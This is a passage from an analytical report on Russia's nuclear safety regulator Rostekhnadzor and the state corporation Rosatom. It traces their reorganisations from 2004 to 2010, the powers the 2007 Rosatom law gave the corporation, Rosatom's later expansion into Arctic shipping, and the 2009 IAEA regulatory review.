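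The difficulty was that ministries managed the services and agencies below them, and only ministries could adopt general rules. A service could issue only "individual" acts, meaning decisions about a particular company or site. If a plant wanted to run an old reactor past its design life, the service could grant or refuse the licence, but the ministry that managed the service would set the requirements all such reactors had to meet. Chuen concluded that ministries had the broadest powers under this system and services the narrowest.

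The regulator's place in this hierarchy changed four times in just over six years:

| From | The regulator answered to | The nuclear industry's body answered to | Who issued the main civilian safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2004 | Ministry of Industry and Energy | The same ministry, and the Defence Ministry for weapons work | Ministry of Industry and Energy |
| 20 May 2004 | The government | The government | Rostekhnadzor, under its July statute |
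| 12 May 2008 | Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology | No ministry; it was now the corporation Rosatom | Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology |
| 23 June 2010 | The government | No ministry | Rostekhnadzor |

### March 2004: one ministry over both sides

Edict 314 turned Gosatomnadzor into the Federal Nuclear Supervision Service and Minatom into the Federal Atomic Energy Agency, and put both under the new Ministry of Industry and Energy. The government's Decree 179 of 7 April made that ministry responsible for policy and rules on industry, defence production, energy and the use of nuclear power. The same minister therefore oversaw both the organisation that ran the reactors and the one that licensed them, and his own job was to keep industry and the power supply going.

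Under Decree 192, signed the same day, the regulator kept its licensing and inspection work, and SEC NRS stayed with it. But it could issue only individual acts, and these had to follow the ministry's acts as well as the law and the orders of the President and the government. Decree 164 listed "ensuring nuclear and radiation safety" among the functions of the Federal Atomic Energy Agency. The agency also organised nuclear exports and supported the commission that dealt with imports of foreign spent fuel, which Gosatomnadzor had opposed.

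The regulator was now less separate from the promoter, the first of the five tests, than at any time since its founding. The government could have argued that the arrangement complied with Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because regulation and promotion still belonged to different bodies. But Chuen reports that in late March the regulator's staff said they did not know how independent they would be under the ministry.

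The reform did not require the government to put every supervisory agency under a ministry. On 7 April the government placed the competition authority directly under itself (Government of the Russian Federation, *Issues of the Federal Antimonopoly Service*, 2004). The nuclear regulator had at least as good a case for the same treatment, since the ministry above it was also responsible for the industry the regulator inspected.

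### May to July 2004: the merger

The March structure lasted ten weeks. Critics pointed out that several supervisors now answered to the ministries they were supposed to watch. The atomic and space agencies complained that their lower status would make it harder to work with foreign governments. On 20 May Putin signed Edict 649, which revised the structure. Commentators saw in the revision the influence of the new prime minister, Mikhail Fradkov, who gained direct control of more bodies.

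The edict took the nuclear regulator out of the Ministry of Industry and Energy and merged it into a new Federal Service for Environmental, Technological and Nuclear Supervision, Rostekhnadzor, which answered to the government as a whole. The largest of the other services in the merger was the industrial supervision service, which was only ten weeks old. It had taken over the mining and industrial inspectorate and received supervisory work from the abolished energy ministry and the state construction committee, according to Rostekhnadzor's own history. A third service handed over its environmental supervision. *Malyshev Appointed Acting Head Of New Russian Regulatory Body* (Dalton, 2004) reported that the official purpose was "to reduce administration barriers". Russian officials generally used that phrase for the permits and inspections that slow businesses down.

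The Federal Atomic Energy Agency left the ministry on the same day. Its head, Alexander Rumyantsev, told Russian reporters "I think it's very positive", according to Arms Control Today's *Putin Reshuffles Atomic Ministry Again* (2004). The regulator and the promoter were again both directly below the government. On the first test, this was clearly better than the March arrangement. But compared with 2003, the official in charge of nuclear safety no longer necessarily ran a separate organisation, which was a loss.

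The merged service had no head for six weeks. Fradkov then named Malyshev its deputy head on 1 July and its acting head on 2 July. Chuen thought the appointment would at least ensure that nuclear work got enough attention during the transition. It also carried over Malyshev's conflict of interest from 2003.

On 30 July the government approved Ordinance 401, which gave the service its duties and restored much of what the regulator had lost in March. The ordinance named Rostekhnadzor as Russia's regulatory body under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and let it adopt federal nuclear safety rules by itself. Rostekhnadzor was now bound by laws, treaties and the orders of the President and the government, and the ordinance did not mention orders from any ministry. It could also take measures to prevent and stop violations. Like Gosatomnadzor, it had no authority over weapons or military reactors.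 The spent fuel dispute led to one new duty, which was to check that imported fuel, or the products of reprocessing it, went back to the supplier country on time where a treaty required this.

Nuclear safety was a small part of Rostekhnadzor. Seven of the 25 kinds of licence listed in the ordinance were nuclear. The others included licences for chemical plants, oil and gas production, pipelines, explosives and hazardous waste. The short-lived nuclear service had been allowed up to 1,369 posts, while Rostekhnadzor was allowed up to 13,119. The nuclear service also had its own head and three deputies. Rostekhnadzor had one head and up to five deputies for all its work, and the ordinance reserved none of these posts for a nuclear specialist. The government could appoint and dismiss the head, and the ordinance set no fixed term or grounds for dismissal.

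### What the atomic agency gained

The Federal Atomic Energy Agency had received its own statute, No. 316, on 28 June, a month before Ordinance 401. Chuen compared it with Minatom's 1997 statute and found that the agency had lost some obligations and gained some powers.

The 1997 text required Minatom to supply information about its enterprises to the government, the nuclear regulator, other inspectorates, public associations, the media and the public. Minatom also had to provide material on the radiation effects of its sites for the state's environmental reviews, and to consider industrial and environmental safety when choosing where to build. According to Chuen, the new statute dropped or replaced these provisions. Safety, which had come first among Minatom's tasks, became less prominent.

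Ordinance 401 partly made up for the loss of the duty to inform the regulator by giving Rostekhnadzor the right to request the information it needed for its decisions. But to make a request, Rostekhnadzor first had to know or suspect that there was something to ask about.

Most of the agency's new powers involved writing rules. It regained the right to submit bills to the government, which it had lost when it stopped being a ministry. It could issue regulations on the accounting and control of radioactive materials and waste, and on permits for transporting them. Some of these powers were probably good for security. For example, the agency could now set rules for how its guards worked with Interior Ministry troops, whereas Minatom had been responsible for guarding its sites but had no authority over the other forces involved.

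Chuen worried most about the agency's power to issue regulations dividing up the work of the federal bodies that reviewed environmental impacts and early project designs. As she read it, this power let the agency decide how much say its own regulator had over new nuclear installations. She wrote only that the statute "appears" to have that effect, and Rostekhnadzor did not yet have a statute of its own. Ordinance 401 later gave Rostekhnadzor the state environmental review of many federal construction projects, and it did not list the agency's regulations among the acts the regulator had to follow. That makes the worst version of her fear less likely, but the agency still had a legal basis for trying to settle in its own favour any question the ordinance left open.

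### Was the merger aimed at the nuclear regulator?

NTI's *Federal Service for Environmental, Technological, and Nuclear Oversight (Rostekhnadzor)* treats the events of 2004 as a restructuring that left the nuclear mandate in the 1995 law unchanged. On this view, which has good evidence behind it, the merger was a by-product of a much larger reorganisation. Zanko's *Анализ изменений системы и структуры федеральных органов исполнительной власти (2004–2016 гг.)* describes how Edict 314 replaced whole categories of government body, including state committees, commissions and "federal supervisions" such as Gosatomnadzor. The mining inspectorate also lost its separate organisation, and no one has suggested that Minatom was hostile to it. Minatom was itself demoted from a ministry to an agency in March, which suggests that it did not design the reorganisation. The Soviet government had also combined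 industrial and nuclear inspection once before, in 1989.

The more suspicious view is that the merger completed a weakening of the regulator that had begun with the attacks on licensing and Vishnevsky's removal. The timing fits, since the regulator ceased to exist as a separate agency within a year of his removal. The same two edicts left the atomic agency's organisation intact, and by the end of June it had new powers. The competition authority's exemption also shows that officials could protect a supervisory agency when they wanted to.

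The merger was more likely a by-product of other aims than a deliberate attempt to cripple the nuclear regulator. Neither Chuen nor NTI offers evidence that the atomic agency asked for it, and Fradkov's wish to control more bodies directly, together with the official drive against duplicate inspections, is enough to explain it. Anyone trying to cripple the regulator in May 2004 could have done so more easily and effectively by leaving it under the Ministry of Industry and Energy.

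The critics have a better case about the merger's effects than the NTI profile allows. The regulator's unchanged mandate is not very reassuring, because Gosatomnadzor had often been unable to use the powers it held on paper, as at Mayak in 1997. But its chairman had dealt only with nuclear regulation and could take a dispute to the top of government and to the newspapers. After the merger, the person with that access was also responsible for coal mines, gas pipelines and chemical works. The government removed this advantage whether or not anyone intended to, and few people remained inside the regulator who would have fought for it as Vishnevsky had.

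Konstantin Pulikovsky, an army general, took over from Malyshev in December 2005. He had commanded troops in Chechnya and then spent five years as Putin's envoy to the Russian Far East. He had no career in the nuclear industry, so he had neither Malyshev's conflict of interest nor his expertise. Nikolai Kutyin replaced him in 2008.

### Under the natural resources ministry, 2008 to 2010

Dmitry Medvedev became president in May 2008 and reorganised the government in his first week. His Edict 724 of 12 May cancelled the part of Edict 649 that had put Rostekhnadzor directly under the government, and moved the service to the Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology. The edict also let ministers give binding instructions to the heads of the services below them, and suspend or cancel those services' decisions unless a federal law set a different procedure for cancelling them. It did not require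 ministers to publish or explain their instructions.

Later that month Putin, now prime minister, signed Decree 404, which set out the details. The ministry would now write federal nuclear safety rules and decide what documents an applicant for a nuclear licence had to submit and how experts were to review them. Rostekhnadzor lost 123 of its 405 headquarters posts, 93 of them to the ministry. Some of the people who wrote the rules may have moved with the work.

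The new ministry did not own or run reactors, so the regulator was further from the promoter of nuclear power than it had been in March 2004. The ministry did have a conflict of interest over minerals and forests. In Interfax's *Medvedev* (2013), Medvedev conceded "a certain discrepancy" when one ministry handles both the commercial use of natural resources and the monitoring of it. For nuclear safety, the larger problem was that a politician could now lawfully overrule the regulator. Rosatom could lobby the minister if it disliked a licence decision, but had itself become a state corporation a few months earlier and was no longer under any ministry.

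NTI writes that the move caused widespread concern about the regulator's authority and independence, especially as Rosatom was expanding nuclear construction in Russia. Medvedev reversed it on 23 June 2010 with Edict 780, which took effect the same day. Accounts that date the change to the autumn are probably based on Decree 717 of 13 September, which rewrote the government's regulations to match the edict.

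The reason for the reversal is unclear. NTI presents it as a response to the worries about independence. The edict's only stated aim is to make state administration of environmental, technological and nuclear supervision more effective. Another possible explanation is the May 2010 explosions at the Raspadskaya coal mine in Siberia, which killed 91 people, since Rostekhnadzor was also responsible for mine safety. Two months after the edict, following that summer's wildfires, Medvedev similarly moved the forestry agency from the agriculture ministry to the government's direct control. A first deputy prime minister had told him that the agency lacked sufficient authority, according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Gives Forestry Agency to Putin* (2010). That government seems to have made a habit of strengthening inspectorates after disasters, so concern about reactors may have been only part of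 the reason, or none of it.

Whatever the motive, the regulator came back stronger in one respect than it had been in 2004, because Edict 780 made it responsible for developing state policy on nuclear supervision as well as writing the rules. It lost general environmental supervision and environmental reviews to another service, but it still set limits on radioactive discharges into air and water and issued permits for them. Vishnevsky had refused Mayak its licence over discharges of this kind.

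Rostekhnadzor no longer had a minister between it and the prime minister, which was the important change for the first test because nobody could now use the power under Edict 724 to cancel its decisions. Medvedev kept this arrangement when he formed his government as prime minister in May 2012, according to Interfax's *Russia replaces ministers in charge of energy sector* (2012).

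## What powers did the 2007 law give Rosatom?

The nuclear industry lost rank in 2004, as the regulator did, but it recovered faster and gained much more. On 1 December 2007 Putin signed Federal Law 317-FZ, which created the state corporation Rosatom to replace the Federal Atomic Energy Agency. The corporation owns and runs most of the nuclear industry, drafts state policy on it and regulates parts of it.

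### Why the industry's leaders wanted a new form

The agency had little standing in government. Nikitin (2007), who chaired Bellona's Environmental Rights Centre in St Petersburg, said its status was equal to that of the federal agencies for tourism and sport. Unlike the earlier ministers of atomic energy, its head was not a member of the government. World Nuclear News' *Putin ratifies law on formation of Rosatom* described the agency as "handicapped" by its low status.

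Many of Minatom's old organisations had become joint-stock companies, state-owned "unitary" enterprises or regional businesses. Some earned good money, while others depended on the federal budget. Nikitin counted about 130 enterprises that the new corporation would bring together. World Nuclear News expected common ownership to make it much easier to coordinate their planning and funding. For example, the new law let Rosatom's board take part of the after-tax profit of the state enterprises under it and add it to the corporation's own income.

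The industry also needed a lot of money for the ten new reactor units it had promised to build in Russia. Nikitin expected it to lobby for investment from aluminium, gas and oil companies.

Sergei Kiriyenko, who took over the agency at the end of 2005, had been prime minister for five months in 1998 and came from outside the nuclear industry. According to Nikitin, he said from his first day that his team would restore the glory of the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, the Soviet ministry that made nuclear weapons. He described the corporation in more commercial terms. Within Russia he wanted "to arrange a normal market", and he thought "the more participants the better". On the world market, Rosatom would be one player among several.

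The domestic half of this claim is hard to reconcile with a law that put almost every Russian nuclear enterprise under one owner. Kiriyenko may have been thinking of suppliers of equipment and building work, where more bidders would have lowered Rosatom's costs. The export half is more convincing. Rosatom would compete with Westinghouse, Areva, Siemens and General Electric, and a seller that controls the reactor designer, the builder and the fuel maker can offer design, construction and fuel in one contract. The law also allowed the state to guarantee Rosatom's obligations.

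The government prepared for Rosatom's creation earlier in 2007. A law of 5 February set special rules for nuclear property and shares, and a presidential decree of 27 April restructured the civilian industry. The civilian companies went into a holding company, Atomenergoprom, whose shares the state later transferred to Rosatom. The Duma adopted Law 317-FZ on 13 November, and the upper house approved it ten days later. World Nuclear News dates Putin's signature to 3 December, although the law's text is dated 1 December. Kiriyenko had expected the corporation to exist by the first quarter of 2008, but Rosatom counts 18 December 2007 as its founding day.

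### The state corporation as a legal form

A state corporation is a non-profit organisation that the Russian state creates by a special law, which also sets its purposes and powers. It has no shareholders or members, and it owns the property that the state contributes to it. Although Rosatom is a non-profit, Article 3 allows it to earn income as long as this serves the aims in the law. It must spend all its profit on those aims.

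The corporate form let Kiriyenko both issue binding regulations and manage state property. A ministry could not normally manage state property under the 2004 reform, and an ordinary company could not issue binding regulations. The corporate form also undid much of the 2004 reform for the nuclear industry by putting policy, property management and some inspection work in the same organisation.

Rosatom is outside the executive branch. Article 3 forbids federal, regional and local authorities to interfere as it pursues its legal aims, except where federal laws provide for it. The 1995 nuclear law is a federal law, so Rostekhnadzor could still license and inspect civilian reactors, and Nikitin exaggerated when he wrote that interfering in the corporation's affairs had become practically impossible. But a minister who disliked one of Rosatom's decisions had no general right to overrule it.

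The President appoints and dismisses Rosatom's director general, after a nomination from the prime minister. He also appoints the supervisory board, which consists of the director general and eight representatives of the President and the government. The board meets at least once every three months. The eight representatives work for Rosatom part-time and may hold state office at the same time. The director general attends cabinet meetings.

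This reversed the position of the early 1990s, when the regulator, not the nuclear ministry, reported directly to the President. Even after Rostekhnadzor left the natural resources ministry in 2010, the government still appointed its head, who had less political weight than the head of Rosatom, whose reactors Rostekhnadzor licensed.

Several bodies can audit Rosatom's finances. Article 3 gives this right to the Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit office, which is the only named auditor that Rosatom's own management bodies do not choose. An accounting firm must check the annual accounts, but Rosatom's supervisory board approves the firm after a tender and sets its fee. The board also appoints the audit commission that checks how Rosatom spends budget money, and the director general appoints the head of internal audit. All of these audits concern finance, so none replaces a safety inspection.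 Article 6 also exempts Rosatom from several controls in the general law on non-profit organisations.

Creditors can sue Rosatom and collect from its property, except for items on a list that the government approves. The state is not liable for Rosatom's debts unless it has agreed to be. People and companies can challenge Rosatom's regulations in court, under the same procedure as for a ministry's regulations.

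Article 3 of the 2007 law exempts Rosatom from the bankruptcy law, and Federal Law 318-FZ, a companion act of the same date, changed the Civil Code so that a state corporation can go bankrupt only if its founding law allows it. Only another federal law can dissolve Rosatom, and its property would then return to the state. The companion act did add one form of personal accountability by including managers of state corporations among the "officials" whom prosecutors can charge with abuse of office.

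### The main articles

Article 2 of the 2007 law defines Rosatom as an "authorised body" that acts in the name of the Russian Federation. Rosatom carries out state management of nuclear energy under the 1995 law, and of the development, manufacture and disposal of nuclear weapons and military reactors. It also issues regulations on the use of nuclear energy.

The 1995 law had separated the management of nuclear energy from the regulation of its safety, and the companion act of 2007 added Rosatom to the management side. The two remained formally separate, but Russian law counts as "state management" some tasks that a foreign nuclear regulator would expect to do itself.

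Article 4 lists Rosatom's aims, which include carrying out state policy, issuing regulations, managing state property, developing the civilian and weapons industries, and ensuring nuclear and radiation safety. It does not rank them. If safety work delays the opening of a reactor, Rosatom's management has to weigh two of its legal aims against each other, unless Rostekhnadzor steps in.

Article 8 lets Rosatom make rules. It can decide how organisations account for nuclear materials, radioactive substances and radioactive waste, how it issues transport certificates, and how guards protect its sites. It can also issue other regulations in its field, unless the constitution, a law, the President or the government has reserved the subject. It can cancel rules left over from Minatom and the Soviet ministries. Its regulations bind federal bodies, regional and local authorities, companies and private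 citizens. In principle that includes Rostekhnadzor, on matters that belong to Rosatom. Rosatom must register and publish its regulations as a ministry would, which gives outsiders some chance to find and contest a bad rule.

Under Article 7, Rosatom licenses organisations outside the Defence Ministry that use nuclear materials for defence work. On the civilian side, it decides whether an organisation is fit to operate a nuclear site, and Rostekhnadzor then decides whether to license the operator. Minatom already had the power to judge fitness in the 1990s. Rosatom owns the company that runs Russia's nuclear power plants, so it judges the fitness of its own subsidiary, and Rostekhnadzor's licensing decision is the only outside check at this stage. Article 7 also lets Rosatom inspect its own companies and certify individual workers in them.

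Rosatom's roles combine most clearly in transport. Suppose a Rosatom company wants to move spent fuel across Russia in a new type of cask. Under Article 10, Rosatom issues the certificates for the shipment and, where the rules require one, for the cask design. The same article makes it responsible for state control of transport safety. Article 15 allows Rosatom to carry the cargo by road, rail, air or water. Rosatom also represents Russia in international organisations on this subject. In the dispute over the Izhora casks in 2000, the government needed a decree to take the matter away from the regulator. Under the 2007 law, Rosatom would have had much more control over the decision from the start.

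According to NTI, Rostekhnadzor also ensures that nuclear materials are transported safely, protected and properly accounted for. Both Rostekhnadzor and Rosatom make accounting rules. Rosatom sets the procedures and reporting forms and keeps the state register of nuclear materials. The federal rules NP-030-19, part of Rostekhnadzor's series of safety standards, set the basic requirements for every organisation that holds civilian nuclear material.

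Under Article 10, Rosatom can also help draft the binding federal safety rules that Rostekhnadzor enforces, and then "agree" them under an established procedure. The Russian verb can mean anything from giving an opinion to giving consent, so the article alone does not settle whether Rosatom has a veto. It makes sense to consult the people who know the plants best, but a regulator that needs the operator's agreement may drop a strict requirement before anyone outside has seen it.

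The table below sorts the main powers by role. The articles are those of the law as passed in 2007.

| Role | What Rosatom can do | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Hold the shares and property that the state contributes; set tasks for the state enterprises under it (Articles 17, 18 and 39) | The government lists property that Rosatom needs its approval to sell. Some fissile material can belong only to the state. |
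| Operator | Build, run and dismantle reactors; make and sell fuel; export; make warheads (Article 15) | Rostekhnadzor licenses and inspects the civilian sites. |
| Policy-maker | Propose nuclear policy, reactor sites, bills and treaties (Articles 7, 8 and 14) | The President, the government and parliament decide. |
| Regulator, civilian | Write rules on accounting, transport and guarding; judge whether operators are fit; control transport safety, and radiation and emergency planning at its own sites (Articles 7, 8 and 10) | Rostekhnadzor shares work on transport, protection and accounting. It licenses sites, and adopts the main safety rules except in 2008–2010. |
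| Regulator, military | License defence work outside the Defence Ministry (Article 7) | Rostekhnadzor has no role. The Defence Ministry oversees its own organisations. |

Two further provisions affect how much the public can learn. Article 7 gives Rosatom the job of informing people about safety and the environment, and Article 9 gives it the powers of a federal body over state secrets. Rosatom drafts the list of information to classify, and its director general approves it. Both duties are normal for an organisation that makes nuclear weapons, but Rosatom also runs power stations, so its director general has authority over what is secret in both its weapons work and its power stations.

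The companion act put Rosatom officials on the government body that coordinates export control, where they could help shape controls on goods their own colleagues were selling. It also required any state body or organisation that decides to build a nuclear installation to cancel the decision or halt construction if new facts show that the installation is less safe than previously thought. This could be a useful safeguard, because the builder often learns of a problem first. But it relies on the builder to report problems against its own interest, so a strong regulator would still be needed when it does not.

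### Who makes the warheads and who checks their safety

Rosatom develops, tests, makes, dismantles and disposes of nuclear warheads, and it develops and supports military reactors. Article 15 also makes it responsible for the reliability and safety of warheads throughout their lives, including after delivery. Article 4 requires Rosatom and the Defence Ministry to keep the stockpile at the level needed for Russia's policy of deterrence. They report to the President each year on the state of the weapons complex.

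The Defence Ministry holds the finished weapons. Its 12th Main Directorate looks after almost all the warheads that Rosatom's factories produce and supplies them to the armed forces, according to Verkhovtsev (2011), a former head of the directorate. The military has had this job since August 1958, when it took over the central storage bases. The ministry also works out the military requirements for new warheads, monitors their development, production and testing, and accepts them into service. When Rosatom hands over a warhead, the nuclear material inside it leaves the stock that Rosatom manages for the state.

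According to Verkhovtsev, the ministry's safety system relies on strict routine. Crews of at least three people handle a warhead in a fixed order of steps, and supervisors check each operation against written instructions. Special vehicles protect warheads from fire, gunfire and overturning. Everyone who handles warheads takes a polygraph test. The precautions are sensible, and the military has more reason than anyone to avoid an explosion at its own base. Verkhovtsev also wrote that no Russian warhead had ever had an accident, but he was describing his own former service, and outsiders had no inspection reports to check his claim against.

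Rostekhnadzor has no authority over this work. At its own weapons factories, Rosatom grants the licences, certifies the workers and carries out state control of radiation around the sites. The Defence Ministry's representatives can object to a faulty product, but they are customers who need warheads, and they have a less direct interest in the people living near the factory. Inside the armed forces, a Defence Ministry body is responsible for the nuclear safety of the stockpile. The President approves that body's statute and the rules on how the ministry and Rosatom work together. He is therefore the lowest official with authority over both, and he has no separate nuclear inspectorate to oversee them.

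Minatom had gained the power to license weapons work by decree in June 2000, and Article 37 of the 2007 law kept in force the licences that the Federal Atomic Energy Agency had issued. Nikitin was therefore probably wrong to write that the law had taken this power from the Defence Ministry. The law seems mainly to have turned an arrangement based on decrees into one that only parliament could change. The 1995 nuclear law had left weapons to later legislation, and no federal law named a licensing body for the weapons industry until the 2007 law gave the role to Rosatom, which also made the weapons.

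The 2007 legislation also allowed Rosatom to be both contractor and customer for weapons work. Article 13 makes it the only contractor for state defence orders in its field and lets the government give it some of the powers of the customer that places those orders. The companion act added Rosatom to the bodies that could act as customer for weapons. This was practical because no other Russian organisation could build a warhead and few could judge the price of one. But a customer that is also the contractor has little reason to reject late or expensive work, so the government, which approves Rosatom's defence order, would have to check for delays and excessive costs itself.

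### The objections, from 2007 to 2009

Critics most often said that Kiriyenko had rebuilt the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building. Kudrik (2007) called the old ministry a state within a state, with almost unchecked power until the Chernobyl disaster. Nikitin began by saying that nobody could resurrect such a giant, but concluded that Kiriyenko had done so and created something more powerful.

The comparison with the Soviet ministry works well for secrecy and for the combination of civilian and weapons work under one head with direct access to the country's leader. In some ways the new corporation had more powers than the ministry. For example, it owned its property and could invest abroad. But the ministry had employed its own inspectors for much of its history, whereas Rosatom's power stations needed licences from Rostekhnadzor. Rosatom also had to publish its regulations and defend them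 in court. The comparison is therefore strongest for the weapons factories, where no outside regulator had a role, and weaker for the reactors.

Nikitin's second worry was privatisation. He saw the corporation as an intermediate stage, in which state property would first become the corporation's and could later pass to private owners. The law gave him some grounds, since Rosatom could sell assets, but he played down the limits on this. The government could require its approval for sales of listed Rosatom property, and the decree of April 2007 had prohibited the privatisation of listed organisations in the weapons complex. Events have not borne out his worry. Almost two decades later, Rosatom is still a state corporation, and the state has kept adding to its tasks instead of selling it.

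He also objected to how Kiriyenko had divided the industry. The profitable businesses went to Atomenergoprom, while old waste, spent fuel and contaminated land went to a separate division that depended on the federal budget. Nikitin argued that this let the commercial side start without those liabilities and left taxpayers to pay for them. The law provided for four reserve funds, paid for by the operators of dangerous sites, to cover safety, physical protection, decommissioning and modernisation. It required Rosatom to keep the decommissioning money in an account at the central bank. Nikitin approved of this idea but thought the funds would stay empty for years, and he doubted that they could soon pay for dismantling even one power plant.

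His strongest objection was that Rosatom would both manage its own enterprises and exercise state control over transport, radiation and emergency measures. The decree that set up the old agency, he wrote, had given it no supervisory powers. He also expected Rosatom's new powers over secrecy to make it harder for the public to notice problems. This argument doesn't depend on Kiriyenko's motives or on what happened to the property later.

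The corporation's supporters answered mainly by pointing to the benefits of unity. Vladimir Katrenko, a deputy speaker of the Duma, said that a single structure for the civilian and defence sides would guarantee concerted management and better coordination in science, weapons work and nuclear safety, according to a report from the news agency ITAR-TASS carried by Bellona (2007). He also expected it to strengthen Russia's position on the world market. His point about coordination has some merit, because a company that owns both the reactor and the waste it produces has more reason to plan for the waste, at least if the money comes out of the same budget. But Katrenko was arguing about how to manage the industry well, and he did not explain why its manager should also hold powers of control.

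Supporters could also point to some concessions. During the bill's passage, the Duma specified that Rosatom could use its profits only for the aims set out in law. ITAR-TASS also reported a decision to publish the corporation's annual reports, except for classified information, on Rosatom's website. The signed law, however, lets Rosatom's supervisory board decide how much of the annual report to publish.

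In his annual address to parliament on 12 November 2009, President Medvedev said that state corporations as a legal form had no future in modern conditions. He wanted those with a fixed lifespan to close when their work was done, and those in competitive markets to become joint-stock companies under state control, some of which the state might later sell. His complaint concerned efficiency and the use of state property and had little to do with nuclear safety. Four days after the speech, an IAEA team of 22 experts began a two-week visit to Russia (IAEA 2009). The team objected to the law on safety grounds.

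Rosatom partly fitted Medvedev's description, because it competed with foreign companies to sell fuel and reactors. But unlike most other state corporations, it also held government powers, and it would have been odd for a joint-stock company to issue binding regulations or license weapons factories. Parliament would have had to move those powers to a ministry or to Rostekhnadzor before converting Rosatom, which would also have largely met Nikitin's objection. The state turned the nanotechnology corporation Rusnano into a joint-stock company in 2011 but left Rosatom as it was.

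### Growth since 2007

Rosatom has grown well beyond the organisation that parliament debated. Nikitin described three branches: civilian nuclear energy, weapons, and a third for safety and basic science. NTI's *State Atomic Energy Cooperation Rosatom*, which relies on the corporation's annual report of December 2010, lists five, with science now separate from safety and a new branch for nuclear icebreakers. It also counts 288 enterprises and scientific institutions, more than twice Nikitin's number, though the two counts may have used different methods. By its tenth anniversary the group had over 300 companies, according to Rosatom's *Global Leader in 10 Years*. In 2016 it generated 196 billion kilowatt-hours, 18.3% of Russia's electricity, which made it the country's largest power producer. A search found no current figure for the group's total revenue.

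Rosatom first expanded into icebreakers, taking over the state's nuclear-powered fleet in 2008. Federal Law 305-FZ of November 2010 then added the operators of nuclear-powered ships to the organisations in Article 4. This made technical sense because the ships' reactors need the same fuel and specialists as other nuclear plants. The fleet is still expanding. According to a Rosatom fact sheet of September 2024, the corporation's icebreaker company ordered the fifth and sixth production ships of its latest class in February 2023, and three months later signed a contract for a vessel to service the new generation.

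Radioactive waste also became a larger part of Rosatom's business. The 2007 law already allowed Rosatom to handle waste and put it in charge of the state's accounting for that waste. Parliament passed a separate law on radioactive waste in July 2011, and a Rosatom enterprise became the national operator for final disposal in 2012. A 2013 amendment to Rosatom's own law covered pollution control and the restoration of contaminated soil, according to Ecolex's database entry *Federal Law No. 317-FZ on the State Atomic Energy Corporation Rosatom* (2007). These changes gave the industry, which Nikitin accused of leaving its waste to the taxpayer, more formal responsibility for that waste, but they also gave Rosatom control of another service that its own power plants need.

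Rosatom moved furthest from its original work when it took on the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along Russia's Arctic coast, which is covered with ice for much of the year. A law of December 2018 put Rosatom in charge of the federal money for the route and let it build port facilities and sign concession agreements for the state, Neftegaz.RU reported. The federal shipping agency still issued permits to sail there, in coordination with Rosatom. In June 2022 Putin signed a law that gave Rosatom this power too, according to Interfax's *Putin signs bill authorizing Rosatom to manage Northern Sea Route shipping*.

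Sergei Novikov, a deputy head of Rosatom, told the Duma that policy, international matters, control and supervision would remain with the Transport Ministry and its agency. The state therefore kept the management and supervision of merchant shipping in separate organisations. The division is less clear in Rosatom's nuclear law, under which the corporation controls the safety of its own nuclear shipments.

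Traffic on the route has held up despite sanctions. Cargo exceeded 37 million tonnes for a second year running, according to www1.ru's *Rosatom is negotiating with China and India on joint work* (2026). Alexei Likhachev, who succeeded Kiriyenko as head of Rosatom in 2016, hoped for a new record. Rosatom has begun to organise deliveries to remote settlements. In October 2025, for the first time in five years, the Chukotka region in the far north-east received all its supplies before the sea froze, and saved at least 100 million roubles on icebreaker escorts. Rosatom planned to supply other Arctic regions from 2026.

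Some of the traffic on the Northern Sea Route is international. A Chinese container ship reached the British port of Felixstowe on 13 October 2025 after a 20-day voyage. In August 2026 Rosatom permitted China's Sealegend Shipping to cross the route as part of a regular container service, according to Interfax's *Rosatom permits China's Sealegend Shipping to transit NSR* (2026).

Bellona reports that Rosatom has also moved into ordinary freight and taken full control of one of Russia's largest logistics companies. In a study of the corporation in wartime, summarised in nuclear-news' *ROSATOM report* (2026), Bellona now describes it as a "multifunctional state instrument" rather than a nuclear company in the usual sense. The expansion has repeated an old problem in a new industry, because Rosatom decides which ships may use the Northern Sea Route, sells them icebreaker escorts and owns a freight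 business that could compete with their owners. A shipping company that thought Rosatom had unfairly refused it a permit would have to complain about an organisation whose head the President appoints and whose icebreakers it might need the following winter.

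## How independent and capable is Rostekhnadzor as Rosatom's regulator?

Rosatom's powers over its own safety would matter less if Rostekhnadzor were a strong check on it. Much of the best evidence on Rostekhnadzor's strength comes from the IAEA, which sent teams of foreign regulators to Russia in 2009, 2013 and 2026 on Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions. Each team compares the country's regulatory system with IAEA safety standards and recommends changes, which the government does not have to make.

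### The 2009 team and the limits of its work

The IAEA's first review team worked in Russia from 16 to 27 November 2009. Its 22 experts included 18 senior regulators from 15 countries, among them the United States, China, France, Ukraine and Cuba, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Russian Federation* (2009). Jukka Laaksonen, the head of Finland's nuclear regulator, led the team. No single government's politics is likely to have shaped the findings of such a mixed group.

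Rostekhnadzor and the natural resources ministry, which then supervised it, had spent much of the year assessing themselves against IAEA standards. They gave the team a list of their weaknesses and a plan to fix them. The team interviewed officials, met the experts at SEC NRS and watched inspections. It visited the Kalinin power plant, the Mayak complex, a site called Nuklon, and a university research reactor and a waste store in Moscow.

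The team reviewed only civilian work, not weapons factories or military reactors. It did not review emergency planning, or most of the rules for old waste sites, because parliament was about to consider a new law on waste. Rostekhnadzor was then checking how more than 2,300 facilities accounted for radioactive substances and waste. The team visited five sites, where it could observe how Rostekhnadzor's inspectors worked but could not determine how safe the sites were.

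### Rosatom on the list of regulators

The team's central legal objection concerned Rosatom itself. Articles 23 and 45 of the 1995 nuclear law (170-FZ) and Articles 2, 4 and 8 of the Rosatom law (317-FZ) listed the corporation as a safety regulator, although it had a large part in promoting and using nuclear energy. When the team counted Russia's nuclear regulators, it left Rosatom out and arrived at five:

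- the natural resources ministry, which wrote the rules
- Rostekhnadzor, which licensed and inspected
- the emergencies ministry, for fire safety
- the Federal Medical and Biological Agency, for radiation doses to nuclear workers and people living nearby
- the consumer protection service, for radiation doses in hospitals, factories and laboratories

The team thought that a single regulator generally works better, and found that the five regulators did not coordinate well. For example, inspectors checked that workers' radiation doses stayed below the legal limit, but no agency made sure that plants kept doses as low as they reasonably could.

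Oversight of transport was worse. Six bodies shared the work, and Rosatom approved packages and shipments, including its own. The IAEA team wrote that this arrangement did not comply with IAEA requirements and recommended that independent bodies issue the approvals.

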